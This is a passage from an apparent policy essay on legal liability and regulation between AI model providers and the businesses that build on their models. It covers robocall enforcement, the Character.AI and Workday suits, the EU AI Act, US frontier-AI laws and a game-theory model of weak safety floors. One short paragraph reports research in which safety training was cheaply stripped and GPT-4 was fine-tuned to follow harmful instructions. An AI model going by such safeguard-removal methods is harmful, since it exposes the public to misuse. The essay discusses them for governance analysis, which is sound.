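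The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) rejected the form as a "generic, blanket, check-the-box 'agreement'" that shifted Lingo's whole duty to its customer. The FCC proposed a penalty of $1,000 for each of 2,000 verified calls. Shortly before the FCC published the notice, Lingo reported that it had signed 13,235 calls showing that phone number, more than Life said it had made in total. The FCC had no time to check the figure and left it out of the penalty calculation.

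Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, or about $250 for each of the 3,978 calls, and agreed to follow a compliance plan. The FCC's *Order* (2024), which contains the settlement, presents Lingo's decision somewhat more favourably, adding that Lingo had relied on earlier checks of Life and on Life's 16-year record as a customer. Those were reasons to trust Life in general, but they could not show that Life's client had a right to use a stranger's phone number.

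The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the three telephone companies. In March 2025, a federal court refused to dismiss the claims against two of the companies, Life and Voice Broadcasting. The plaintiffs then settled with all three companies in two agreements, according to Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*. The *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) ended the case against Lingo and bars the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims against it again.

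Kramer ignored the lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable for the calls, though he dialled none of them, because the calling firms had acted as his agents. It recommended awarding each voter $2,500 under federal and state law, tripled to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly. The district judge accepted the recommendation, The Center Square reported.

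| Party | Its part | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer | Planned the calls and wrote the script | A $6 million FCC penalty, which he says he will not pay; $22,500 in damages; acquittal on 22 state charges |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the software that made the voice | No penalty or lawsuit over the calls; it suspended the account responsible |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls | A court judgment on terms agreed with the plaintiffs |
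| Lingo | Put 3,978 calls on the network with a false A | A $1 million FCC penalty; dismissal of the voters' claims |

The criminal jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that his defence argued in part that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary and that the message never named him. The acquittal did not block the civil case, where the plaintiffs had to meet a lower standard of proof.

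Lingo was several steps away from Kramer and had probably never heard of him, yet it is the only party known to have agreed to a large payment. It paid for its own false signature rather than for Kramer's message. ElevenLabs contributed more to the deception, because the calls would have had little point without a convincing voice. But no rule required it to check whether Biden had agreed to the cloning, or to vouch for the customer who asked for it. In this case, a specific duty that a regulator could enforce mattered more than a company's contribution to the harm.

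The form Life signed also resembles the flow-down clauses in AI contracts. Such a clause may let a model provider recover money from the homework company later, but if AI regulators followed the FCC's reasoning, the provider could not use the clause as proof that it had done its own checks.

### The case for treating a model provider like a carrier

A model provider could argue that it deserves the protection that telephone companies have had. The argument has five premises:

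1. A company that serves the general public cannot know what each customer intends.
2. A company that passes on its customers' words is not responsible for what those words say.
3. The person who misuses the service is responsible, and victims or prosecutors can pursue that person.
4. If the company were liable as well, it would have to inspect private messages and turn away lawful customers who looked risky.
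5. A model provider is in the same position, because it serves all kinds of businesses, and their users decide what to ask.

It would follow that a provider should be liable only if somebody tells it about specific misuse and it does nothing.

The fourth premise is the strongest. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 19 misusers along with about 200 innocent pupils. A provider that had to pay for every misuser it missed would have good reason to block everyone it flagged, and might refuse to serve tutoring companies at all. The third premise is weaker in practice because fraudsters hide and relays help them do so, but that is equally true of telephone fraud.

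The most serious objection is to the second and fifth premises together. A carrier delivers the words it receives, while a model composes new ones. When the fraudster types "write an email from a bank asking the customer to move her savings", the model writes the email, including the reassuring tone and perhaps a plausible reason for the transfer. A phone company that did the same for its callers would be an accomplice in the ordinary sense, at least if it understood what it was doing.

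The provider could reply that the user still chooses the purpose, and that a word processor with good templates also supplies text. This reply is more convincing if the fraudster writes the email himself and asks the model only to correct the spelling, since the model's part is then close to a carrier's. It is less convincing if he asks for a plan to defraud pensioners and the model suggests the bank email, because the model has then contributed the idea as well as the words. In New Hampshire, Kramer wrote the words, ElevenLabs' software added the voice, and Lingo only carried the sound.

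Courts could therefore vary the standard of liability according to what the model contributed. A provider might be liable for harmful text that users supply only if it has actual notice of that text, but liable in negligence for harmful material that its model adds. In a long conversation, the users' material and the model's would often be hard to separate, and courts would need a record of the conversation to try. Still, this approach fits Reed and colleagues' suggestion that responsibility should depend on each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

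Another objection is that common carriers were protected in return for serving the public without unreasonable discrimination. It would have been harsh to hold a carrier liable for misuse by customers it was not free to refuse. Model providers can choose their customers. Anthropic, for example, could cut off Windsurf because it had no duty to serve it. If Congress imposed such a duty, as Ramzanali and Rajan propose, providers would have a much better claim to the same protection.

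The argument also relies on a partly outdated picture of telephone law. The law firm Mintz writes in *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream* that the FCC now expects voice companies to be "active participants" in preventing illegal robocalls, "not simply conduits". Carriers are still protected against defamation suits, but they can now face penalties for each call if they fail to check whom they deal with. In the Voxbeam notice, the FCC applied the same maximum penalty of $25,132 per call to common carriers and other voice companies.

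### Section 230

Websites have stronger protection than carriers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that comes from "another information content provider". If a fraudster posts a fake investment offer on a forum, his victims generally cannot sue the forum as the offer's publisher, even if someone had reported the post to the forum. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

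Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A model provider whose model writes a fraudulent email seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it, so Section 230 probably would not cover the email. The provider has a better case if the model only repeats a passage the user pasted in or quotes a website accurately. No appeals court appears to have settled the question. Character Technologies, the defendant in the best-known AI liability case so far, did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss the claims.

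### Google and the Character.AI case

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, the company's app for talking to invented characters.

The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company. In 2024, Google hired them back and licensed the company's technology. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app originated at Google and that Google had supplied the computing power to run it.

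In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

Conway allowed two theories of liability against Google. The first was that Google had made a component of a defective product. A component maker is not usually liable just because a customer puts a sound component into a bad design, but it can be if it participates substantially in integrating the component, as Garcia alleged Google did with its models. The second was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies by allegedly supplying essential computing services while knowing about the dangers.

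The ruling established only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could make Google liable. Garcia has not had to prove them, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The alleged facts were also unusual. A typical model provider has never employed the homework company's founders and does not help design its tutor. Under the component theory, it could argue that it sold the same model to everyone and took no part in the integration. That argument would be weaker if its engineers had helped the homework company set up the product, as providers sometimes do for large customers.

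### Other cases along the chain

Courts have been more willing to hold a business responsible for the AI it presents to the public. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. By the same reasoning, the homework company could not blame its AI tutor for misinforming a pupil's parents about the price of a subscription.

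*Mobley v. Workday* is a claim against a company further up the supply chain. Derek Mobley says employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs after Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. If the theory succeeds, a supplier that makes a decision on a customer's behalf can be directly liable to the person affected. The theory would apply best to AI that ranks or rejects people. It would do little for the pensioner, because the model provider made no decision about her for the homework company.

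A newer case may affect what counts as adequate care. California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of making misleading statements about safety.

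The suit is about OpenAI's own conduct, not a wrapper company's product. But if a court decided what monitoring a careful model provider should do, people harmed through other companies' products could cite the decision. OpenAI would answer that a company has more control over its own tests than over a customer's users. That is true, but OpenAI can still monitor the requests that reach it through its API.

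No US court appears to have decided whether a company that merely sells access to a model is liable for harm caused by another company's product. The lawsuits so far mostly involve a provider's own chatbot, a supplier with unusually close ties to its customer, or software that makes decisions for the customer.

### Europe's rules for makers of components

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, directly addresses component makers and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

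An injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

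A component maker is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was defective, it made the product defective, and the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the product's design or in instructions from the product's maker.

Suppose a teddy bear that went on sale in Europe in 2027 explained how to light a match, as the Kumma bear did, and a four-year-old burned herself following its instructions. Her family could sue the toymaker, and also the importer if the toymaker was outside the EU. To recover damages from the model provider, they would have to show that the model itself was defective.

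The provider would argue that a general-purpose model should be able to explain matches to adults, and that the mistake was putting it in a toy. This defence seems strong if the toymaker ignored the provider's instructions. It is weaker if the provider advertised the model as suitable for children, or if the model failed to follow clear instructions to avoid dangerous subjects. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use can include the predictable behaviour of children.

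If both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then argue over how to share the cost. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to the family. A clause that makes the toymaker responsible for its users could still help the provider recover the money from the toymaker, but only if the toymaker can pay.

The pensioner would have a harder case in Europe. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not money lost to fraud. She would also have to argue that a model is defective because it follows a criminal's instructions. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based AI liability in 2025, so she would have to rely on her own country's ordinary negligence law.

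Even for injuries, liability without fault has critics. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for businesses that deploy AI agents would discourage them from using agents if they could not practically manage or insure against the risk. That concern is reasonable for a two-person tutoring company, but a large model provider can spread the cost over many customers. If insurers charge more for models with poor safeguards, the provider will also have a reason to improve its safeguards before anyone is hurt.

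## What AI laws require of model providers and of businesses built on their models

AI statutes require some precautions before anyone is hurt, whereas courts usually examine a company's precautions afterward. The European Union's AI Act covers both companies that make models and companies that build products on them, but the main American laws on frontier models cover only the model makers.

### The homework company's role under the AI Act

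The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, from an AI system, the finished product that people use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the three roles the Act creates. A model provider develops the model. A system provider supplies an application, often built on another company's model. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

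The homework company is a system provider because it develops the tutor and sells it under its own name, even though it did not build the model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market wherever they are established, so the company would have the same role if it were based in Texas and sold to pupils in Spain. A school that bought the tutor for its classes would be a deployer, but a pupil using it at home would not, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

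A company whose tutor only explains algebra has light duties. It must make sure pupils know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It must also make the tutor's output detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible, and will probably need the model provider's help. These transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, although products already on sale by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. The company must also take steps to help its staff understand AI.

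The company has more duties if it sells schools a version that marks homework, because the Act treats evaluating what students have learned in educational institutions as a high-risk use. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. It must also monitor how the system performs after sale and report serious incidents.

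The company could not avoid this with a line in its terms of service saying "not for grading". Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. The disclaimer would not help if the company's brochure showed a teacher marking essays with the tutor.

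An aggregator such as OpenRouter is harder to classify under the Act because it sells access to models it did not develop, rather than a finished product such as a tutor. The Act has a category for distributors of AI systems, but their duties mainly concern high-risk systems, so a company that only passes requests along may have very few obligations.

### What stays with the model provider

The model provider keeps its own duties when another company builds on its model. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes an exception for a model whose maker has explicitly excluded the EU market. A small business that put such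 a model into a product for European customers could be responsible for documenting it without having seen its internals.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These risks include those that arise from the model's use, so the provider must consider what people do with it through the homework company.

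A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. It requires every signatory with such a model to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must monitor a model after release and adopt safeguards proportionate to the risk, which can include controls on who gets access. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. They also write that following the Code creates a legal presumption of compliance, but the 2026 law that amended the Act states that such codes do not create one.

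If one of the homework company's twenty misusers asked for help making a biological weapon, the request would pose a risk that the Act requires the model provider to reduce. A request for a single fraudulent email impersonating a bank probably would not, because one fraud has no significant effect on the EU as a whole. The Act therefore gives the model provider a reason to monitor for the rarest and worst misuse, but leaves ordinary crime mostly to the provider's own policies.

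The European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, but a national authority normally supervises a system built on an unrelated company's model. An investigation into the homework tutor could therefore involve a national authority for the tutor and the Commission for the model.

### What the two companies must tell each other

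Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the model provider must give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum information required, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, the formats it accepts and the kind of data used to train it. The provider may protect its trade secrets.

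A high-risk product needs more. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, rewrote two rules in Article 25:

- **A model inside a high-risk system.** The system provider and its supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The help must be enough for the system provider to comply fully with the Act.
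- **An existing system turned to a high-risk use.** The business that changes the system's purpose becomes its provider. The original provider must hand over documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly said that its system is not to be made high-risk.

If the homework company built its marking tool directly on a model, the rule about written agreements would apply, and the supplier could not opt out. If it adapted somebody else's finished chatbot, the chatbot's provider could avoid the duty to help by clearly prohibiting such adaptations. The amendments also introduced fines for breaking either rule, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

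Providers that build on another company's model may struggle to obtain the technical evidence they need, both before and after their product goes on sale. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, for which they worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions that the provider of a recruitment system would have to answer. Their paper analyzes the rules from the buyer's side and does not measure how often suppliers refuse. Still, a small tutoring company is unlikely to get better treatment than a large bank.

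A business that builds on another company's general-purpose AI model can complain to the European Commission if it thinks the supplier has broken the EU's rules on such models. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), opened on 31 July, accepts complaints in any official EU language. The business must identify itself and give reasons. The Commission promises confidentiality, though a supplier with only a few such customers might guess who had complained.

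Almost all this information goes from the model provider to the homework company. The Act does not require the homework company to send user codes back to the model provider or tell it about accounts closed for misuse. A grading tool's provider would have to report a serious incident to the authorities, but that duty begins only after the incident has occurred.

### When changing a model makes a business its provider

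A business that significantly modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties, but only for the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission assumes a modification is significant if it uses more than one third of the computing power that the original training took.

Businesses often do not know how much computing power the original training took. According to the law firm Freshfields, if they cannot estimate it, they should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

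Suppose the homework company trains a frontier model further on its best tutoring conversations. It collects 5,000 tokens of text for each of its 200,000 pupils, or one billion in all, and the model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A common estimate of the computing power is

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company would have to do roughly 5,600 times as much training to become a model provider. Even the lower threshold for other general-purpose models is about 56 times the compute it used.

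This spares almost every small business from duties it could not meet, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which further training on common, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The homework company could accidentally make its tutor more likely to answer dangerous questions while remaining thousands of times below the threshold.

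### The dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices |
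| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency for chatbots; enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of output by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as education and recruitment |
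| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which can include toys |

Article 25 is one of the postponed rules, so the Act does not require a supplier to the homework company's marking tool to sign an agreement about information and access until December 2027. Before then, the company has to rely on Article 53 and whatever it can negotiate.

The bans that began on 2 December come closest to requiring a wrapper company to look for misuse. They cover systems made to produce the banned material, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and whose providers lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble mentions filters, training a model to refuse, and ways to detect abuse. For providers that keep control of a system through a website or platform, it adds following up on misuse and reporting it.

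If the homework company let pupils edit photographs, it would need safeguards in case a pupil uploaded a picture of a classmate. Only the model provider could train the model to refuse, but the ban covers systems, so it does not seem to apply directly to a company that supplies only the model.

### American laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. They must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report on the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use and the results of risk assessments. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety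 incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report incidents, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits begin in 2028.

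The homework company has no duties under these laws because it has not trained a frontier model. Even a wrapper company with $2 billion in revenue would fall outside SB 53 if it only bought access to a model. Training that model further would not normally bring the company under the law either, because California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model.

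The laws do cover use by third parties indirectly. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to others to use or combine with other software, which includes selling API access. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so bank fraud against one pensioner falls far below the threshold.

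If one of the twenty misusers caused a catastrophe with the model's help, the model provider would have to report it. The homework company might find out first, since it knows the user, but would have no duty to tell anyone. It could use the reporting channel that California must also offer to the public.

SB 53 can also make a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow its published framework. If the framework says the company monitors all API traffic for weapons requests, California can penalize it for failing to do so. The law does not require this particular promise, so a provider with a vaguer framework has a lower risk of penalties.

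New York has opened registration for large frontier developers. The robocall database, by contrast, lists thousands of resellers as well as the big carriers. A register of only a few well-known AI companies will not help anyone find a relay or check a reseller.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, does reach resellers. It requires the makers of widely used image, video and audio generators to build in a hidden disclosure that the content is artificial. A maker that licenses its system to another business must include a flow-down clause, a contract term requiring that business to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the maker learns that the business has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Under a 2025 amendment, the law takes effect on 2 August 2026. The requirement works because the duty is narrow and a maker can test a sample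 of the output, whereas a contract term about catching fraudsters would be much harder to check.

### Laws for the company that faces the user

California's 2025 companion-chatbot law, SB 243, puts its duties on the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available to users. The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

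The operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

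The homework tutor would probably fall outside the law if it discussed only homework. If it remembered each pupil, asked about their day and encouraged them to come back for a chat, it might count as a companion. The homework company would then have all these duties, and the model provider would have none unless it ran its own companion chatbot.

This division makes sense for the break reminders, because only the homework company knows how long a pupil has been talking, and it may also know the pupil's age. It makes less sense for dangerous advice, because the model generates the words. The operator can add a filter, but the law gives it no right to information about how the model handles conversations about suicide. The EU's information duties would help here.

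### Who has each duty

| Law | Monitoring for misuse | Identifying users | Answering for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: models | Providers of the most capable models, as part of reducing systemic risk | Nobody | Model provider, through fines |
| EU AI Act: systems | System provider, for intimate images and child abuse material; performance monitoring for high-risk systems | Nobody | System provider or deployer, through fines |
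| California SB 53 | Nobody, unless a developer's own framework promises it | Nobody | Large frontier developer, through penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody directly | Nobody | Large frontier developer, through fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody directly | Nobody | Large frontier developer |
| California SB 243 | Operator, for suicide and self-harm | Nobody; some duties begin when it knows a user is a minor | Operator, through lawsuits by injured people |

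No law in the table gives any company a general duty to identify its users. Model providers that check passports or company records are following their own policies or other laws, such as export controls. Of the laws in the table, only SB 243 gives an injured person a specific right to damages. Fines under the others, like the FCC's penalties, do not go to victims.

### Whether to regulate businesses that modify models

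Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, ask whether laws should directly cover businesses that alter other companies' models. They call these businesses downstream developers and include those that retrain a model or add tools around it. They do not consider businesses that use a model unchanged.

The first argument for applying the law to businesses that modify models is that they can easily undo a model provider's safety work. Researchers have removed safety training at low cost while leaving most of a model's abilities intact. In one experiment, researchers secretly trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. Modifications can also make a model more capable. In another study, most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and retraining typically cost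 less than 1% of the original training. If the law binds only the model provider, a regulator may have no power over the business that made the dangerous change. A model provider could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent to do.

The main objection to regulating these businesses is that there are too many of them, and most are small. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, though that figure includes customers that did not modify the models. A regulator could inspect only a tiny share of these businesses. Compliance costs might lead honest start-ups to give up while careless ones ignored the rules. Many businesses would also be unable to comply, because they reach the model through an API and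 cannot see enough of it to judge its risks.

Williams and colleagues also found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because reports of misuse rarely establish whether somebody had modified the model. They therefore base their case for regulation mainly on what researchers have shown to be possible.

Lawmakers could instead make model providers deal with the risk. Providers can limit what customers may change, screen those customers, and leave a safety margin when they test a model, in case somebody later improves it. Several already do some of this. But a provider responsible for every modification might forbid useful ones or store customers' conversations for longer. Providers also have little control over open models that anyone can download. Gardhouse and colleagues support action by model providers for some risks, such as prohibited content,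 because one change to the model is more reliable than thousands of separate safeguards in products.

Williams and colleagues propose a middle course. Governments would first issue voluntary guidance and require model providers to take likely modifications into account. They would investigate whether modified models were causing harm, and regulate the businesses that modify them only if those measures proved insufficient. Three questions would then decide which businesses to cover:

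1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the business has no new duties.
2. Has the business intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards? If so, it is covered.
3. Does it have another reason to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk? A warning from the model provider would be one, as would a large gain in dangerous abilities or heavy use of computing power.

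A covered business would have to register with the authorities, explain what it had changed, and show either that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk. It might do this by showing that the model stayed within the limits of the original provider's safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. This would be much cheaper than writing a new safety case.

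This test is better targeted than the EU's because it would cover a business that deliberately strips out safeguards, however little computing power the business used. It is weaker against accidental damage. If the homework company retrained its tutor on algebra and unknowingly damaged the safeguards, the second question would not cover the company. The third would cover it only if it had reason to suspect a problem, and a company that never tests its model may have no such reason.

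A warning from the model provider would give it that reason. Williams and colleagues suggest that model providers voluntarily notify businesses whose modifications appear to have increased risk. Lawmakers could require this when the retraining happens on the provider's servers. The provider could test the model with the same short set of dangerous requests before and after each retraining and send the customer the results. The homework company would then have to repair the tutor or explain to a regulator why it had not.

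## Whether a duty on one company weakens the effort of the other

A law that made the homework company responsible for its tutor's safety could also lead the model provider to do less. Suppose that without the law, the provider catches 12 of the 20 misusers and the homework company catches another 6. The law requires the homework company to make sure at least 17 lose access. The provider could then cut its monitoring until it caught only 5, knowing that the homework company would have to find the other 12. The homework company would work much harder, but the total caught would fall from 18 to 17.

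Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show that there is a general risk of a duty on one company weakening the other's effort. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reports that the paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 July 2026.

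### How the model works

The model has a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose AI model, and a company that adapts it for one market. The last two correspond to a model provider and a wrapper company. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the provider's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The provider chooses how much to invest in its model's performance and safety, or stays out of the market.
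3. The wrapper company chooses how much performance and safety to add, or stays out. If either company stays out, neither earns anything.
4. The product goes on sale, and the companies split the revenue in an agreed proportion.

Each company wants only to maximise its own profit, and the provider correctly predicts how the wrapper company will react. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they choose:

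provider's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

wrapper company's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The provider's model has safety β₀ and the finished product has safety β₁, so the wrapper company adds β₁ − β₀. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue r, and the provider receives a fraction δ of it. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the formulas square the investments, each improvement costs more than the last. The regulator sets safety floors of θ₀ for the provider's model and θ₁ for the finished product.

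Without regulation, each company adds safety until the cost of adding more would exceed its share of the extra revenue. The provider therefore chooses β₀ = δr/2c₀, and the wrapper company adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5 in arbitrary units. Each company makes 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

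Now suppose the regulator requires only the wrapper company to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. If the provider invests nothing, the wrapper company will still reach 0.49 by itself, because doing so costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, a small profit. The provider also receives 0.245 and spends nothing. That is more than its old profit of 0.1875, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

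Lower floors can reduce safety more. The provider gains by investing nothing whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875, so whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 therefore cuts the product's safety by almost a quarter, while a floor below 0.375 has no effect.

The table applies the same formulas to several rules.

| Rule | Safety of the provider's model | Safety of the product | Provider's profit | Wrapper company's profit |
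|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Wrapper company must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Wrapper company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Wrapper company must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and wrapper company 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict minimum safety standard for the wrapper company alone raises safety, but the provider then invests just enough to keep the wrapper company from giving up, and takes all the profit.

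### Why the result does not depend on these numbers

The wrapper company voluntarily adds an amount of safety *a* = (1 − δ)r/2c₁. Under a floor, it would add more than *a* rather than lose the sale, and it breaks even when it adds √(2*a*θ₁).

If the floor is only just below the product's unregulated safety, √(2*a*θ₁) is larger than *a*, because the unregulated safety is larger than *a*. The provider can therefore shift a substantial amount of work onto the wrapper company, and it loses only its share of the revenue that the small drop in safety takes away. A regulator can make that loss smaller than the provider's saving by setting the floor close enough to the unregulated level. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some floor of this kind backfires.

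Letting the companies renegotiate the revenue split does not solve the problem. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit under the 0.49 floor, the provider takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245. The wrapper company makes no profit, and the product's safety is still 0.49.

The full version adds performance, written α. Revenue becomes pα₁ + rβ₁, where p is the revenue from each unit of performance, and the provider's cost becomes

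Aα₀² + 2Kα₀β₀ + Bβ₀².

A is the cost of performance and B is the cost of safety. K is positive if working on one makes the other more expensive, and negative if it makes the other cheaper. The wrapper company's cost for whatever it adds has the same form, with its own constants. Laufer and colleagues show that a weak floor can backfire whenever, for both companies, K is less than each of √(AB), Ar/p and Bp/r. Under those conditions, both companies would invest in safety as well as performance without being required to.

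The June 2025 version of the paper states this theorem with a floor just below the safety of the provider's own model. This is evidently a mistake, because a floor of 0.24 would have no effect in the example above. For the argument to work, the floor must be just below the safety of the finished product.

### When floors on both companies work

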